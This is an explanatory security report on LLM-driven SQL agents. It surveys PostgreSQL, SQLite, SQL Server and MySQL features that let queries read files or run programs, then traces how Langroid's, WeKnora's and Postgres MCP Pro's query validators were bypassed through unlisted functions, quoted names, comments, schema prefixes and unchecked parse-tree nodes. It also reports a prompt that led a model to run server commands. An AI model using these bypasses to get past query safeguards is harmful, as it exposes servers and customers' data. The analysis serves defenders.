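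Untrusted languages are not part of a default database, so a superuser has to install them. According to the PostgreSQL manual, only superusers can then create functions in them. But any role can call a new function unless its creator withdraws that permission. If a superuser writes a Python function that reads any file by name, perhaps for maintenance, an agent with an ordinary role can call it from a SELECT statement.

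The last route is to load compiled code into the server. PostgreSQL's *LOAD* describes a statement that does this, for libraries that change how the server behaves. The library's code runs inside the server process, so it can do harm without starting a separate program. Superusers can load a library from anywhere the server can read. Other roles can load only libraries that an administrator has placed in one plugins directory, which, according to the blog post *all your gucs in a row local preload libraries*, "is empty everywhere".

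Configuration settings can load libraries too. The setting `session_preload_libraries` lists libraries that the server loads at the start of each connection, which helps with debugging and measuring performance. According to postgresqlco.nf, a reference site for PostgreSQL's settings, only superusers and roles with a specific grant can change it, and changes don't affect connections that are already open. Ordinary roles can change a related setting, `local_preload_libraries`, but it can load libraries only from the plugins directory. By default, none of these settings loads anything, and a SELECT can't use them to load a library into its own session. They are the main reason write access to the server's configuration is so dangerous.

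### What the predefined roles allow

Before PostgreSQL had predefined roles for file and program access, a nightly job that loaded a server file had to run as a superuser. With these roles, an administrator can grant only that ability. No ordinary role belongs to the predefined roles by default.

An agent's database role can be dangerous even if it isn't a superuser. PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles* describes `pg_execute_server_program`, `pg_write_server_files` and `pg_read_server_files` as meant for trusted users and warns that someone could use them to gain superuser-level access. Members of the first can run programs as the server's operating system account, and members of the second can write files wherever the server can. `pg_read_server_files` doesn't allow writing, but it could expose a password or key that leads to the same level of access.

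Membership in `pg_read_server_files` doesn't by itself let a role call `pg_read_file`. In the PostgreSQL mailing list thread *pg_read_server_files doesn't let me use pg_ls_dir() or pg_read_file?*, a user granted the role to a test account, but PostgreSQL still refused to list a directory. Kyotaro Horiguchi, a PostgreSQL developer, replied that each function also needs its own EXECUTE grant. Without those grants, members can read server files through COPY but not by calling these functions in a SELECT. An agent with this role that can run only SELECT statements is therefore safer than the role's name suggests, but a single EXECUTE grant on `pg_read_file` would let it read files.

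The similarly named role `pg_read_all_data` lets members read every table in the database but gives no access to server files.

### Does PostgreSQL consider this a vulnerability?

The PostgreSQL project does not regard a superuser's ability to run programs as a flaw, although someone registered the program form of COPY as a vulnerability, CVE-2019-9193, in 2019. According to the description in Red Hat's *CVE-2019-9193*, superusers and members of `pg_execute_server_program` can run arbitrary code as the database's operating system user, and this ability is "enabled by default".

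That April, the project replied in a statement, PostgreSQL's *CVE-2019-9193* (2019), that it believed the entry was filed in error and that the feature worked as documented. By design, PostgreSQL has no security boundary between a superuser and the operating system account that runs the server, and it had none before version 9.3 added the program form of COPY. For the same reason, PostgreSQL refuses to run under the operating system's all-powerful account, usually called root. The project advised never granting superuser access to remote or otherwise untrusted users.

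The CVE entry remained in place after the reply. In 2023, someone reported that version 13.7 was also vulnerable, although the entry covers only versions 9.3 to 11.2. Lane (2023), in *BUG #18193*, answered that the entry was "erroneous in full". The reporter was right that version 13.7 behaves the same way, and so does version 19. Upgrading PostgreSQL to get rid of this CVE therefore does not remove the feature.

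In November 2025, Steve Chavez suggested to PostgreSQL's developers that people should be able to build the server without the program form of COPY, because the predefined role offers no protection once an attacker has become a superuser. Heikki Linnakangas (2025) replied that a superuser has many other ways to reach a shell. A patch on the PostgreSQL mailing list, *Add enable_copy_program GUC to control COPY PROGRAM*, proposed a setting to switch the feature off, as one layer in a broader defence. The feature would stay on by default, and changing the setting would require a restart.

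Linnakangas is right that such a switch would not contain a superuser. A superuser could still load a library, write a function in an untrusted language or rewrite the server's configuration. The switch could be worth having because it might stop an attacker who knows only the most common method, but connecting an agent as a superuser would still be unsafe.

PostgreSQL's position rests on the assumption that only trusted people act as superusers. An agent that connects as a superuser breaks that assumption, because text from strangers can shape its queries. One can therefore reject CVE-2019-9193 and still consistently treat the Langroid case, in which an application passed a model's SQL to whatever role the developer had configured, as a real vulnerability in the application.

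### SQLite has no accounts to restrict

Unlike the other systems here, SQLite has no database server. It is a library that an application loads into its own process, and the whole database is usually a single ordinary file. Because nobody logs in, SQLite has no roles and no statements for granting or revoking permissions. Any SQL the application passes to it runs with the application's permissions.

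For a SQL agent, this means any damage happens on the machine that runs the agent. That machine may hold the agent's source code, its other data and its API key for a commercial model. SQLite also has no roles to limit what a query can do if a validator misses something, though a developer might choose it because it seems too small and simple to be dangerous.

SQLite's ATTACH statement adds a second database file to the current connection so that one query can combine data from both. It is on by default and needs no permission. A query that can use ATTACH can open any SQLite database that the application can read, such as one belonging to another customer or another program on the same machine. It can't read a text file this way, because SQLite rejects files that aren't in its own format.

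ATTACH can also create files. If the named file doesn't exist, SQLite normally creates it, and later statements can store text in it. The result is a database file, but some programs run instructions they find in a file and ignore the bytes around them. ATTACH can therefore be dangerous if the application can write to a folder where another program looks for scripts. A SELECT-only rule helps here because a SELECT can't contain an ATTACH statement.

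SQLite can also load extensions, which are libraries of compiled code that run inside the application. This feature is off by default for security reasons, but some AI applications turn it on to add vector search, which finds text with a similar meaning. Depending on how the developer enables loading, SQLite may also make a function called `load_extension` available to SQL. A SELECT can then load any suitable library file that the application can read. In Python, the usual method of enabling extensions makes this function available, so if a developer loads one trusted extension at startup and forgets to turn loading off again, the agent can call the function.

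SQLite's command-line program is riskier than the library because it adds commands that run programs, as well as the functions `readfile` and `writefile`, which can read and write files from inside a SELECT. An agent has access to these features if its tool passes SQL to the command-line program instead of the library, unless the developer starts that program in its safe mode.

### SQL Server's defaults are stricter

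Microsoft SQL Server ships with most of its dangerous features switched off. Its counterpart to PostgreSQL's superuser is a role called `sysadmin`.

The best known of these features is `xp_cmdshell`, a built-in SQL Server procedure that passes a command to the Windows shell and returns the output as rows of text. Administrators have long used it to move files and start maintenance scripts. When a member of `sysadmin` calls it, the command runs under the Windows account of the SQL Server service. Other users need permission to execute the procedure, and an administrator must first set up a separate Windows account to run their commands.

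`xp_cmdshell` has been off by default since SQL Server 2005, but a `sysadmin` can turn it on with SQL and then use it. The default therefore protects a server against accounts with limited permissions, but it is only a small obstacle to an agent that connects as `sysadmin` and can run any statement.

SQL Server's OLE Automation procedures are less well known than `xp_cmdshell` but almost as powerful. OLE Automation is an old Windows technology that lets one program control components of another. The procedures create and use these components, some of which can read and write files or start programs. The procedures are off by default, but a `sysadmin` can turn them on in the same way as `xp_cmdshell`. Using them requires membership in `sysadmin` or explicit permission.

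SQL runs procedures through a separate statement, so a SELECT can't directly call `xp_cmdshell` or the OLE Automation procedures. A validator that accepts only a single SELECT would normally reject both.

OPENROWSET appears inside a SELECT, where a table name would normally go. Its bulk form reads a file and returns the contents as rows or as one large value. This works without enabling any server setting, but the user needs a permission for bulk operations, which ordinary accounts lack. SQL Server opens the file under its own Windows account if the user logged in with a SQL Server password, or with the user's file permissions if they logged in with a Windows account.

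The other form of OPENROWSET connects to an outside data source for a single query, without an administrator registering that source first. OPENDATASOURCE does much the same. Depending on the drivers installed, the source might be another database server or a spreadsheet on disk. Both features require the "Ad Hoc Distributed Queries" setting, which is off by default. If an administrator has turned it on and the driver allows such connections, what a query can reach depends largely on the credentials used for the outside source. These features don't start programs themselves, but an attacker can use them to get from the database to another system.

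### MySQL's FILE privilege

In MySQL, a single permission, `FILE`, covers both reading and writing files on the server, and new accounts don't have it unless an administrator grants it. An account with `FILE` can read a file inside a `SELECT` using the function `LOAD_FILE`. It can also write the results of a `SELECT` to a new file on the server using the clause `INTO OUTFILE`. This may be the clearest case of a `SELECT` that does more than fetch data, since it involves no function.

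The `secure_file_priv` setting can limit these operations to one directory or disable them. MySQL's official Linux packages set it to a dedicated directory. The server also does not overwrite existing files, so tampering with configuration is harder than with PostgreSQL's `lo_export`. MySQL has no SQL statement for running operating system commands, but it can load functions from compiled libraries. The danger is therefore greatest where a user with the FILE privilege can write to the directory that holds those libraries.

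### What managed cloud databases remove

Many organisations rent a managed database, where a cloud company runs the server and the customer gets only a database connection. The cloud company withholds the permissions that would let customers run programs on its machines.

Amazon RDS, for example, gives its PostgreSQL customers a role called `rds_superuser`, which is not a real superuser, and Google's Cloud SQL has a similar role called `cloudsqlsuperuser`. Customers of these services can't use COPY to open server files or run programs, and they can't install untrusted languages such as PL/Python. Both companies also withhold MySQL's FILE privilege. Microsoft lists `local_preload_libraries`, a setting for loading libraries, as read-only in Azure HorizonDB, its managed PostgreSQL service. Azure SQL Database, Microsoft's managed version of SQL Server, leaves out `xp_cmdshell` and the OLE Automation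 procedures.

Cloud companies may replace some of the features they remove. Amazon offers PostgreSQL extensions that copy data to and from its file storage service, and another that starts a customer's own cloud functions, which are small programs that run on demand. A SELECT can call these extensions once an administrator has installed them and granted them access to the storage or the functions. An agent that can use them can send data out of the database or start code elsewhere in the customer's account.

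These protections apply only to managed services. A company that installs PostgreSQL on a rented virtual machine gets every feature of a normal installation and decides who becomes a superuser.

### The features compared

In the table, "on by default" means the feature works in a standard installation for anyone with the necessary permission. The last column shows whether a SELECT can use the feature directly, without calling a custom stored function.

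| Feature | What it can do | Who can use it | On by default? | Can a SELECT use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL: COPY with a server file | Read and write files | Superusers; members of `pg_read_server_files` (to read) or `pg_write_server_files` (to write) | Yes | No |
| PostgreSQL: COPY with a program | Run programs | Superusers; members of `pg_execute_server_program` | Yes | No |
| PostgreSQL: file-reading and directory-listing functions | Read files, list directories | Superusers; roles with a grant on the function; `pg_monitor` for some listings | Yes | Yes |
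| PostgreSQL: `lo_import` and `lo_export` | Read and write files | Superusers; roles with a grant on the function | Yes | Yes |
| PostgreSQL: `file_fdw` extension | Read files, run programs | Superusers and some predefined roles define the table; others may query it if granted access | No | Yes, once the table exists |
| PostgreSQL: untrusted languages | Read and write files, run programs | Superusers create functions; any role can call them unless the creator prevents it | No | Only through an existing function |
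| PostgreSQL: LOAD and preload settings | Run compiled code in the server | Superusers; other roles only from the plugins directory or with a grant | Yes, but nothing is preloaded | No |
| SQLite: ATTACH | Open and create database files | Anyone whose SQL the application runs | Yes | No |
| SQLite: `load_extension` | Run compiled code in the application | Anyone whose SQL the application runs | No | Yes, if enabled for SQL |
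| SQLite command-line program: `readfile` and `writefile` | Read and write files | Anyone whose SQL the program runs | Yes, but absent from the library | Yes |
| SQL Server: `xp_cmdshell` | Run programs | `sysadmin`; others with a grant and a separate Windows account | No | No |
| SQL Server: OLE Automation procedures | Read and write files, run programs | `sysadmin`; others with a grant | No | No |
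| SQL Server: OPENROWSET, bulk form | Read files | Users with a bulk operations permission | Yes | Yes |
| SQL Server: OPENROWSET with an outside source, and OPENDATASOURCE | Query other servers and some kinds of file | Depends on the driver and the credentials for the source | No | Yes |
| MySQL: `LOAD_FILE` and INTO OUTFILE | Read files, write new files | Accounts with the FILE privilege | Usually, within one directory | Yes |

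## How were Langroid's successive filters for dangerous functions bypassed?

Until May 2026, Langroid's SQL agent ran any query the model wrote. Version 0.63.0, released on May 27, limited the agent to SELECT statements and blocked a list of dangerous names. In the first week of July, two advisories described ways around this filter. The list left out most of PostgreSQL's functions for inspecting server files. Version 0.64.0 covered those functions but recognised a call only when it was written in the most common way. Version 0.65.1 instead takes function names from the parse tree, where different ways of writing the same call give the same name.

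| Advisory | Versions affected | What the agent blocked | What got through | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 27: CVE-2026-25879 | Before 0.63.0 | Nothing | Any SQL that the database role allowed | 0.63.0: a SELECT-only rule and 17 text patterns |
| July 2: CVE-2026-50180 | Up to 0.63.0 | Other types of statement; text that matched a pattern | Seven PostgreSQL functions that inspect server files; SQL Server's OPENDATASOURCE | 0.64.0: one pattern for the whole family of PostgreSQL functions |
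| July 6: CVE-2026-54760 | Before 0.65.1 | Other types of statement; ordinary calls to those functions | The same PostgreSQL functions, written differently | 0.65.1: a blocklist check on names from the parse tree |

In all three cases, an attack could succeed only if the agent's database role had permission to use the feature in question.

### No validator before version 0.63.0

Langroid provides a ready-made SQL agent, `SQLChatAgent`, which users connect to a database of their choice. Langroid's documentation page *sql_chat_agent* includes the agent's older source code, which had no validator. When the model issued a query, the `run_query` function logged the SQL, sent it to the database and saved any changes. Comments in the code mention UPDATE, INSERT and DELETE, so Langroid's developers clearly expected the agent to change data as well as read it.

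If the database rejected a query, the same function asked the model for a corrected version. The model could therefore have fixed an attacker's query that failed because of a mistake.

The original advisory, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-25879* (2026) reproduces, includes a demonstration on PostgreSQL. The agent used DeepSeek-V3 and connected as `postgres`, the usual superuser. The prompt presented its SQL as part of a routine software test. The model sent the SQL to the query tool, and PostgreSQL ran a harmless command on the server. This showed that a chat message could lead to remote code execution, but the conditions favoured the attacker, because a superuser can run programs by default and DeepSeek-V3 was already an old model by 2026.

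According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-25879* (2026), a record of the vulnerability, the CVE number was reserved on February 6, more than three months before the fix arrived in version 0.63.0.

### What version 0.63.0 blocked

The advisory recommended parsing every query, accepting only permitted operations and blocking dangerous commands. Langroid's developers added a validator that made two checks before a query reached the database.

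The validator first searched the query text for 17 patterns, ignoring case. Most of the patterns were just a function name or the opening words of a statement. If none matched, the validator parsed the query with sqlglot, an open-source SQL parser, and checked the type of each statement. By default, it accepted a query only if every statement in it was a SELECT.

Developers could add other statement types to the permitted list. If they trusted an application's users, they could also restore the old behaviour by setting `allow_dangerous_operations` to true.

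The two checks overlapped. Nine of the 17 patterns covered things that a SELECT can't do directly, such as creating a function, loading an extension into PostgreSQL or calling `xp_cmdshell`. The SELECT-only rule would have rejected those anyway. The other eight covered names and clauses that can appear inside a SELECT, including `lo_import`, `load_extension`, OPENROWSET and MySQL's INTO OUTFILE. The validator had no other protection against features of this kind, so it accepted any that were missing from the list.

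The nine overlapping patterns were a second, incomplete line of defence for developers who had permitted more types of statement. For example, the pattern for PostgreSQL's COPY matched only the word "copy" with "program" somewhere after it, so it would have missed the form of COPY that reads or writes a server file. An agent permitted to use COPY statements could therefore have read or written server files if its database role allowed it.

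The validator also blocked some innocent queries because it searched the raw text without distinguishing SQL commands from the text a query was looking for. For example, it would have rejected a support manager's search for tickets containing the phrase "a copy of the loyalty program".

### Ten names, seven of them missing

A researcher who goes by tonghuaroot found the first gap soon after version 0.63.0 was released on May 27. The test output in OSV's *GHSA-pmch-g965-grmr* (2026), an advisory in a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, is dated May 28.

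The advisory compares the patterns with ten PostgreSQL names. Three matched and seven did not.

| Name | What it returns | Did 0.63.0 block it? |
|---|---|---|
| `pg_read_server_file` | Nothing, because PostgreSQL has no such function | Yes |
| `pg_read_binary_file` | The contents of any kind of file | Yes |
| `pg_ls_dir` | The names of the files in a directory | Yes |
| `pg_read_file` | The contents of a text file | No |
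| `pg_stat_file` | A file's size and dates | No |
| `pg_ls_logdir` | A list of the server's log files | No |
| `pg_ls_waldir` | A list of the files in which PostgreSQL records changes before applying them | No |
| `pg_ls_tmpdir` | A list of temporary files | No |
| `pg_ls_archive_statusdir` | A list of files that track the archiving of those change records | No |
| `pg_current_logfile` | The location of the current log file | No |

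The first row differs from the advisory, which describes `pg_read_server_file` as a function that returns a file's contents. The PostgreSQL manual lists no function of that name, but it does list a predefined role called `pg_read_server_files`. Langroid's pattern matched the name with or without the final "s".

Blocking a role's name gives almost no protection, because a query can read a file without naming the role that permits it. The name would appear in a statement granting the role, but the SELECT-only rule already rejected those statements. The filter therefore caught only two of the nine real functions in the table.

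Whoever wrote the list may have mistaken the role for PostgreSQL's main file-reading function, which would explain why the list included `pg_read_binary_file` but not the better-known `pg_read_file`. The advisory repeated the mistake. Its tests confirmed that the validator rejected `pg_read_server_file`, but they couldn't reveal that no such function exists, because a rejected query never reaches the database, which would have reported the error.

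Of the seven missing functions, only `pg_read_file` returns a file's contents. The others return names, sizes, dates and locations, which could help an attacker decide which file to read.

The researcher tested five of the missing functions against the patterns from the released package, and the validator accepted all five. Four then ran on a temporary PostgreSQL server, although `pg_current_logfile` returned an empty value. `pg_read_file` returned the text of a file the researcher had placed there for the test.

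The researcher passed SQL directly to a copy of the validation code, without using a language model, reasoning that the validator's decision depends only on the query and its own settings. This is a fair way to test a filter, but it doesn't show how often a model would write such a query, which depends on the model and the application.

### The gaps for SQL Server and SQLite

OSV's advisory also describes two gaps that affect other databases, though its live tests covered only PostgreSQL.

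On SQL Server, the patterns blocked OPENROWSET but not OPENDATASOURCE, which also connects to outside data sources. Both can appear inside a SELECT, so the SELECT-only rule did not help. However, SQL Server disables such connections by default.

Langroid's SQLite pattern looked for "attach" followed by "database", but the second word is optional in SQLite. The shorter form matched none of the 17 patterns.

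The SELECT-only rule still blocked ATTACH by default. When sqlglot parses a query for SQLite, it classifies ATTACH as its own statement type, with or without the optional word DATABASE. The default list of permitted types contained only SELECT, so the validator rejected the statement. This did not require the rule's developers to know SQLite's grammar.

The gap became dangerous only if a developer added ATTACH to the permitted types, perhaps so that the agent could combine two databases. The patterns would still have blocked the longer form of the statement, but the agent could have used the shorter form to attach any database file the application could access.

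### Version 0.64.0 recognised only one way of writing a call

The July 2 advisory, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-50180* (2026) also summarises, proposed that Langroid's developers either write a broader text pattern or check the name of every function call in the parse tree. It noted that the parse-tree check would still work despite changes in spacing, comments and capital letters, but would take more work to maintain across different databases. It called the broader pattern "sufficient" to close the immediate gap.

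Version 0.64.0 used the broader pattern. It matched any name that began with `pg_read`, `pg_stat`, `pg_ls` or `pg_current_logfile` and was followed by an opening parenthesis, with only spaces allowed between them. This covered all ten names in the table and would also cover any future PostgreSQL function with one of those prefixes.

Requiring the parenthesis was sensible because without it, the pattern would also have blocked queries to many harmless PostgreSQL views, which are stored queries that people use like tables. These views have names such as `pg_stat_activity`, which administrators query to see who is connected.

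The proposal also added OPENDATASOURCE to the patterns and made the word DATABASE optional in the ATTACH pattern. It extended the ban on creating functions to several other kinds of database object, including function languages and foreign tables, which can represent files on the server.

But PostgreSQL accepts the same function call in more than one written form. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54760* (2026), published on July 6, a query could get past the new pattern with quotation marks around the function's name, a comment between the name and the parenthesis, or a schema name in front. (In PostgreSQL, a schema is also a named group of tables and functions.) All of these have ordinary uses. Names that contain spaces need quotation marks, for example, and PostgreSQL ignores comments when it runs a query.

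OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2577* (2026) describes a test that used Langroid's actual patterns, the sqlglot parser and a disposable PostgreSQL 16 server on which the agent had a superuser role. The validator rejected an ordinary call to `pg_read_file` but accepted three rewritten versions, each of which returned the contents of a harmless test file.

The example with a schema in front also had quotation marks around the function's name. The schema alone would not have bypassed the filter, because the name would still have come directly before the parenthesis and matched the pattern.

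The proposed pattern was weaker in one respect than those it replaced. In version 0.63.0, the patterns for `pg_read_binary_file` and `pg_ls_dir` matched the name alone, without requiring a parenthesis, so they would have caught those two functions even with quotation marks around the name or a comment after it. The July 2 advisory described its proposal as "strictly broader, not narrower", but its tests covered only ordinary calls. Its suggested regression tests, which developers rerun to check that a fix still works, had the same limitation, covering five PostgreSQL functions, ATTACH and OPENDATASOURCE in a single form each.

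Someone probably reported the weakness in the new pattern before the public learned of the flaw it was meant to fix. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-54760* (2026) shows that the number for the later flaw had been reserved since June 15, more than two weeks before the July 2 advisory. The four days between the advisories therefore don't show how long it took to defeat the pattern.

A better patch would have been easy to write, which makes the quick one harder to justify as a stopgap. The validator already parsed every query to determine its statement type, but it ignored the rest of the parse tree, including the function names. The July 2 advisory had even noted that a check on the parse tree would withstand comments.

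### Version 0.65.1 checks names from the parse tree

OSV's later advisory recommended that Langroid stop relying on text patterns to detect dangerous calls. According to the security company Miggo, the validator in the repaired version, 0.65.1, parses each query and finds every function call in the syntax tree. It then converts each function name to a standard form and compares it with a blocklist of names and prefixes.

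Suppose a query calls `pg_read_file` with quotation marks around the name, a schema in front and a comment before the parenthesis. The comment doesn't affect the function's name in the parse tree. The validator removes the schema and quotation marks and converts the name to lowercase. This leaves `pg_read_file`, the same name it gets from an ordinary call. That name is on the blocklist, so the validator rejects the query.

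Converting names to lowercase makes the validator slightly too strict, but this does no harm. PostgreSQL treats quoted names as case-sensitive, so a quoted name in capitals would not call the real function, yet the validator still rejects it.

Blocking functions by prefix is an important part of the repair. The advisory gave eight examples of names to block, including `pg_read_file`, `lo_import` and `load_extension`. A blocklist with only those eight names would have closed one gap but reopened part of another, because it would have missed five of the nine real functions in the earlier table, including `pg_ls_logdir` and `pg_current_logfile`.

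Miggo reports that the text patterns still run before the new check, while SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-54760*, an analysis by another security company, reports that the new check replaced them. Miggo's account seems more likely because the advisory proposed adding the check after the existing parsing step, and some of the patterns cover features that are not function calls. For instance, MySQL's INTO OUTFILE is a clause in a SELECT, so a search for function names would miss it. If Langroid's developers had removed the patterns, they would have needed another way to block it.

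The difference matters to a developer who uses MySQL or wonders why a harmless query keeps failing, but it doesn't affect the PostgreSQL bypass, because in both accounts the validator now checks normalised function names.

The new check is still a blocklist. If a company's administrator has written a function that reads server files, a SELECT that calls it will pass unless the function's name is on the list. The check also can't identify a table's data source, so it would accept a query on an existing table whose rows come from a server file.

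Both OSV's advisory and SecureLayer7 recommend a database role with few permissions as a further safeguard, in particular one without `pg_read_server_files`. Developers should also check for EXECUTE grants on `pg_read_file`, since even members of `pg_read_server_files` need one to call that function.

### Related flaws and later releases

The repair in May covered only the SQL agent. Langroid also has an agent for Neo4j, a database that stores information as a network of linked records and uses its own query language, Cypher. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langroid package* reports that this agent also sent the model's queries to the database without validation. An attacker who could influence the prompt could read or destroy all the data. If certain optional procedures were enabled on the server, the attacker could also run commands and access files there. The advisory compares this flaw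 to the one Langroid's developers had just repaired in the SQL agent.

Langroid's repairs had also fallen short outside SQL, in a third agent, which answers questions about tables of data by running Python expressions. After a vulnerability in 2025, Langroid's developers added a filter for dangerous Python code. Attackers could bypass it, partly because one of its checks returned "false" for invalid input instead of raising an error that stopped the process. According to a later advisory, an attempt to isolate the code cleared its local variables but left Python's built-in functions accessible. Each of these flaws could lead to remote code execution.

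Another flaw let users bypass the model. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54771* (2026), Langroid versions before 0.65.3 did not check who had sent a tool call. In an application with a public chat window, a user could type a call in the format that the model normally produces, and Langroid might run the tool directly, even if the model would have refused to write the SQL. The SQL validator should still have applied, because it was part of the function that runs queries.

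Snyk's *langroid*, a page from a company that tracks vulnerabilities in software packages, lists ten Langroid releases between October 12 and October 25, 2026, ending with version 0.69.16. At the end of October, Snyk counted 11 known vulnerabilities across all versions and none in 0.69.16. The clean record is a good reason to upgrade, but weak evidence that nobody can bypass the current filter. Version 0.63.0 was new when tonghuaroot tested it, and its filter failed the next day.

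## Does checking the parsed query work better than searching its text?

Checking the parsed query works better because a parser discards comments and reduces different spellings of a name to one before the validator checks it. But the validator still has to check every part of the query. Two AI database tools parsed queries exactly as PostgreSQL does, but their validators missed parts of them. In Tencent's WeKnora, this let attackers run commands on the database server. In Postgres MCP Pro, it let them read the server's files, and no release had fixed the problem by December 2, 2026. A third tool, pgAdmin, used a parser that ended a piece of quoted text in a different place than PostgreSQL did.

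| Product | How the validator read a query | What it failed to check | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeKnora before 0.2.5 | Text patterns | All function names; table names that followed a comment | 0.2.5 |
| WeKnora 0.2.11 | PostgreSQL's own parser | Anything inside an array or row expression | 0.2.12 |
| Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 | PostgreSQL's own parser | The names of functions in the FROM clause | None yet |
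| pgAdmin 9.16 | sqlparse, a separate parser | Statements that sqlparse mistook for quoted text | 9.17 |

### What a parser removes

PostgreSQL first splits a query's text into tokens, such as words, numbers and symbols. It then applies grammar rules to arrange the tokens into a parse tree, as *50.3. The Parser Stage*, Crunchy Data's copy of a PostgreSQL manual chapter, explains. Comments never reach the grammar rules because, according to postgres-notes' *Lexical Structure*, PostgreSQL in effect replaces them with spaces.

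pglast is a Python library that returns PostgreSQL's parse trees. In the *Examples of usage* section of its documentation, it parses a tiny query with and without a comment in the middle, then compares the two trees and finds them equal. The trees record different positions in the text, but the comparison ignores those.

Parsing also converts unusual spellings of a name to the ordinary one. PostgreSQL lets people write characters in a name as numeric codes. In the mailing list thread *4.1. Lexical Structure* (Johnston and Saburov, 2026), Saburov asked for a column called "data" with two of its letters written as codes, and PostgreSQL returned an error that the column "data" did not exist. A search of the query's text for "data" would have found nothing.

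Langroid's developers gained this advantage when they moved their function check to the parse tree. Checking the tree also prevents false alarms when a query only searches the data for a blocked phrase. The phrase appears in the tree as a constant, which a check on statement types or function names ignores.

### One query as a tree

This query totals the larger orders in each region:

```sql
SELECT region, SUM(amount)
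FROM orders
WHERE amount > 100
GROUP BY region;
```

PostgreSQL's parser turns the query into roughly this tree. The name to the left of each colon is PostgreSQL's name for that type of node.

```text
SelectStmt
├─ results
│  ├─ ColumnRef: region
│  └─ FuncCall: sum
│     └─ ColumnRef: amount
├─ FROM
│  └─ RangeVar: orders
├─ WHERE
│  └─ A_Expr: >
│     ├─ ColumnRef: amount
│     └─ A_Const: 100
└─ GROUP BY
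   └─ ColumnRef: region
```

A validator first checks the top level of the parsed query, where `SelectStmt` identifies the statement as a SELECT. A SELECT-only rule must also apply to the levels below, because PostgreSQL allows a SELECT to contain a DELETE in a `WITH` clause.

The first result is a `ColumnRef`, a reference to the column `region`. The second is a `FuncCall` named `sum`, in lowercase because PostgreSQL ignores capitals in unquoted names. The validator can compare this name with its list of functions. The function's argument, the column `amount`, appears below the name. The validator has to check it too, because an argument can itself be a function call.

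The FROM clause holds a `RangeVar`, which names the table `orders`, and the validator can compare that name with a list of permitted tables. The WHERE clause holds an expression with the operator `>`, a column on the left and the constant 100 on the right. The GROUP BY clause refers to `region` again.

Someone could replace the 100 with a function call, perhaps to round a number, and the query would still be valid. Function calls can replace values almost anywhere else in a query too, so a validator that checked functions only among the results would miss many calls.

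A validator cannot determine from the parse tree what the names in a query refer to, even if it inspects the whole tree. Crunchy Data explains that the parser applies fixed syntax rules and looks nothing up in the database. The tree shows `orders` where a table should be, but `orders` could be a view that calls other functions, or a `file_fdw` table that reads a file on the server. The tree also holds only the symbol for an operator, not the function PostgreSQL uses to carry it out, and an administrator can define new operators. PostgreSQL works out what the names mean in a later stage, after the validator has let the query through.

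### WeKnora's first validator searched the text

WeKnora is an open-source framework for searching documents and answering questions about them. Its agent has a tool that queries the application's PostgreSQL database. OSV's *GHSA-pcwc-3fw3-8cqv* (2026), an advisory published on January 9, reproduces part of the tool's early validator, which had an allowlist of eight tables. To find the tables in a query, the validator searched the text for the word FROM or JOIN, followed by whitespace and a name.

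The advisory describes two gaps, together known as CVE-2026-22687. The validator did not check for dangerous functions, so a query could call the ones that inspect server files. Its pattern for finding table names also did not allow for comments, which PostgreSQL accepts in place of a space between two words. If a comment came between FROM and a table's name, the pattern missed the name, and the validator did not compare it with the allowlist. An attacker could then read tables that were not on the list, including those with other customers' data.

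The list of tables was adequate for this purpose, but the validator missed some of the names it should have checked against it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22687* (2026) gives 0.2.5 as the fixed version.

### The second validator skipped part of the tree

By version 0.2.11, WeKnora had a much more elaborate validator. Kodem's *CVE-2026-30860*, which reproduces the project's advisory, lists its seven phases:

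1. Check the query's length and look for null bytes, characters that some programs treat as the end of a text.
2. Parse the query with PostgreSQL's own parser.
3. Reject anything with more than one statement.
4. Reject anything other than a SELECT.
5. Inspect the contents of the SELECT.
6. Compare the tables with an allowlist.
7. Search the text for suspicious keywords.

The advisory rates six of these phases as working and the fifth as incomplete. In the fifth phase, a function called `validateNode` examined one node at a time, with separate code for several types of node, including subqueries, function calls and column references. For a type cast, which converts a value to another type, it called itself on the value inside. Such a validator moves down the tree this way, so each type of node that can contain others needs code that passes its contents on for inspection.

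`validateNode` had no such code for array expressions or row expressions. An array holds a list of values, such as a customer's three phone numbers, and a row expression groups several values into one record. When the validator reached either of these, it reported no error and did not check the contents, so it missed any function call inside.

The remaining phases did not close this gap, because the query was still a single SELECT and could name only permitted tables. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-30860* (2026), an attacker could use the gap to run commands on the database server. WeKnora's database role must also have had permission to call the functions involved, which by default only a superuser has. OSV's *CVE-2026-30860* (2026) records that version 0.2.12 fixed the flaw.

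The advisory recommends that the validator inspect arrays and rows at any depth and use a strict blocklist of dangerous functions. The blocklist alone would not have helped, because the validator would never have checked the hidden function against it. The advisory also suggests withholding permission to run administrative functions, which is better because PostgreSQL checks that permission wherever the call appears.

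The advisory names the missing node type as `ArrayExpr`, but when someone writes an array in a query, PostgreSQL's parser produces `A_ArrayExpr`. pglast's documentation lists both types, and `ArrayExpr` appears only after PostgreSQL has worked out what the names in the query mean. Developers who check their own validators for this gap and add code only for `ArrayExpr` could believe they had closed it while the validators still ignored arrays.

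Version 0.2.12 also fixed a different kind of flaw in the same tool. GCVE's *GHSA-2f4c-vrjq-rcgv* (2026) reports that any logged-in customer could read other customers' API keys and private messages, because WeKnora did not separate customers' rows in three of the tables that the tool could query. The validator could not prevent this by checking table names, even correctly, because the tables were permitted but contained other customers' rows.

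### Postgres MCP Pro did not check functions in the FROM clause

Postgres MCP Pro is an MCP server that lets AI agents query and tune PostgreSQL databases. Its restricted mode is stricter than WeKnora's validator. It checks each query against two allowlists, one for node types and one for functions. If the developers had forgotten about arrays, restricted mode would have rejected every query that contained one, which would have been inconvenient but safe.

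The gap, CVE-2026-85620, involved functions in the FROM clause, which PostgreSQL lets a query use as if they were tables. For example, `generate_series` can supply a row for every month of the year, so that a sales report shows a zero for months without sales. The parser represents such a function with a node called `RangeFunction`. The developers had included this node type in the list of permitted types, but as VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* explains, the validator did not check the name of the function inside.

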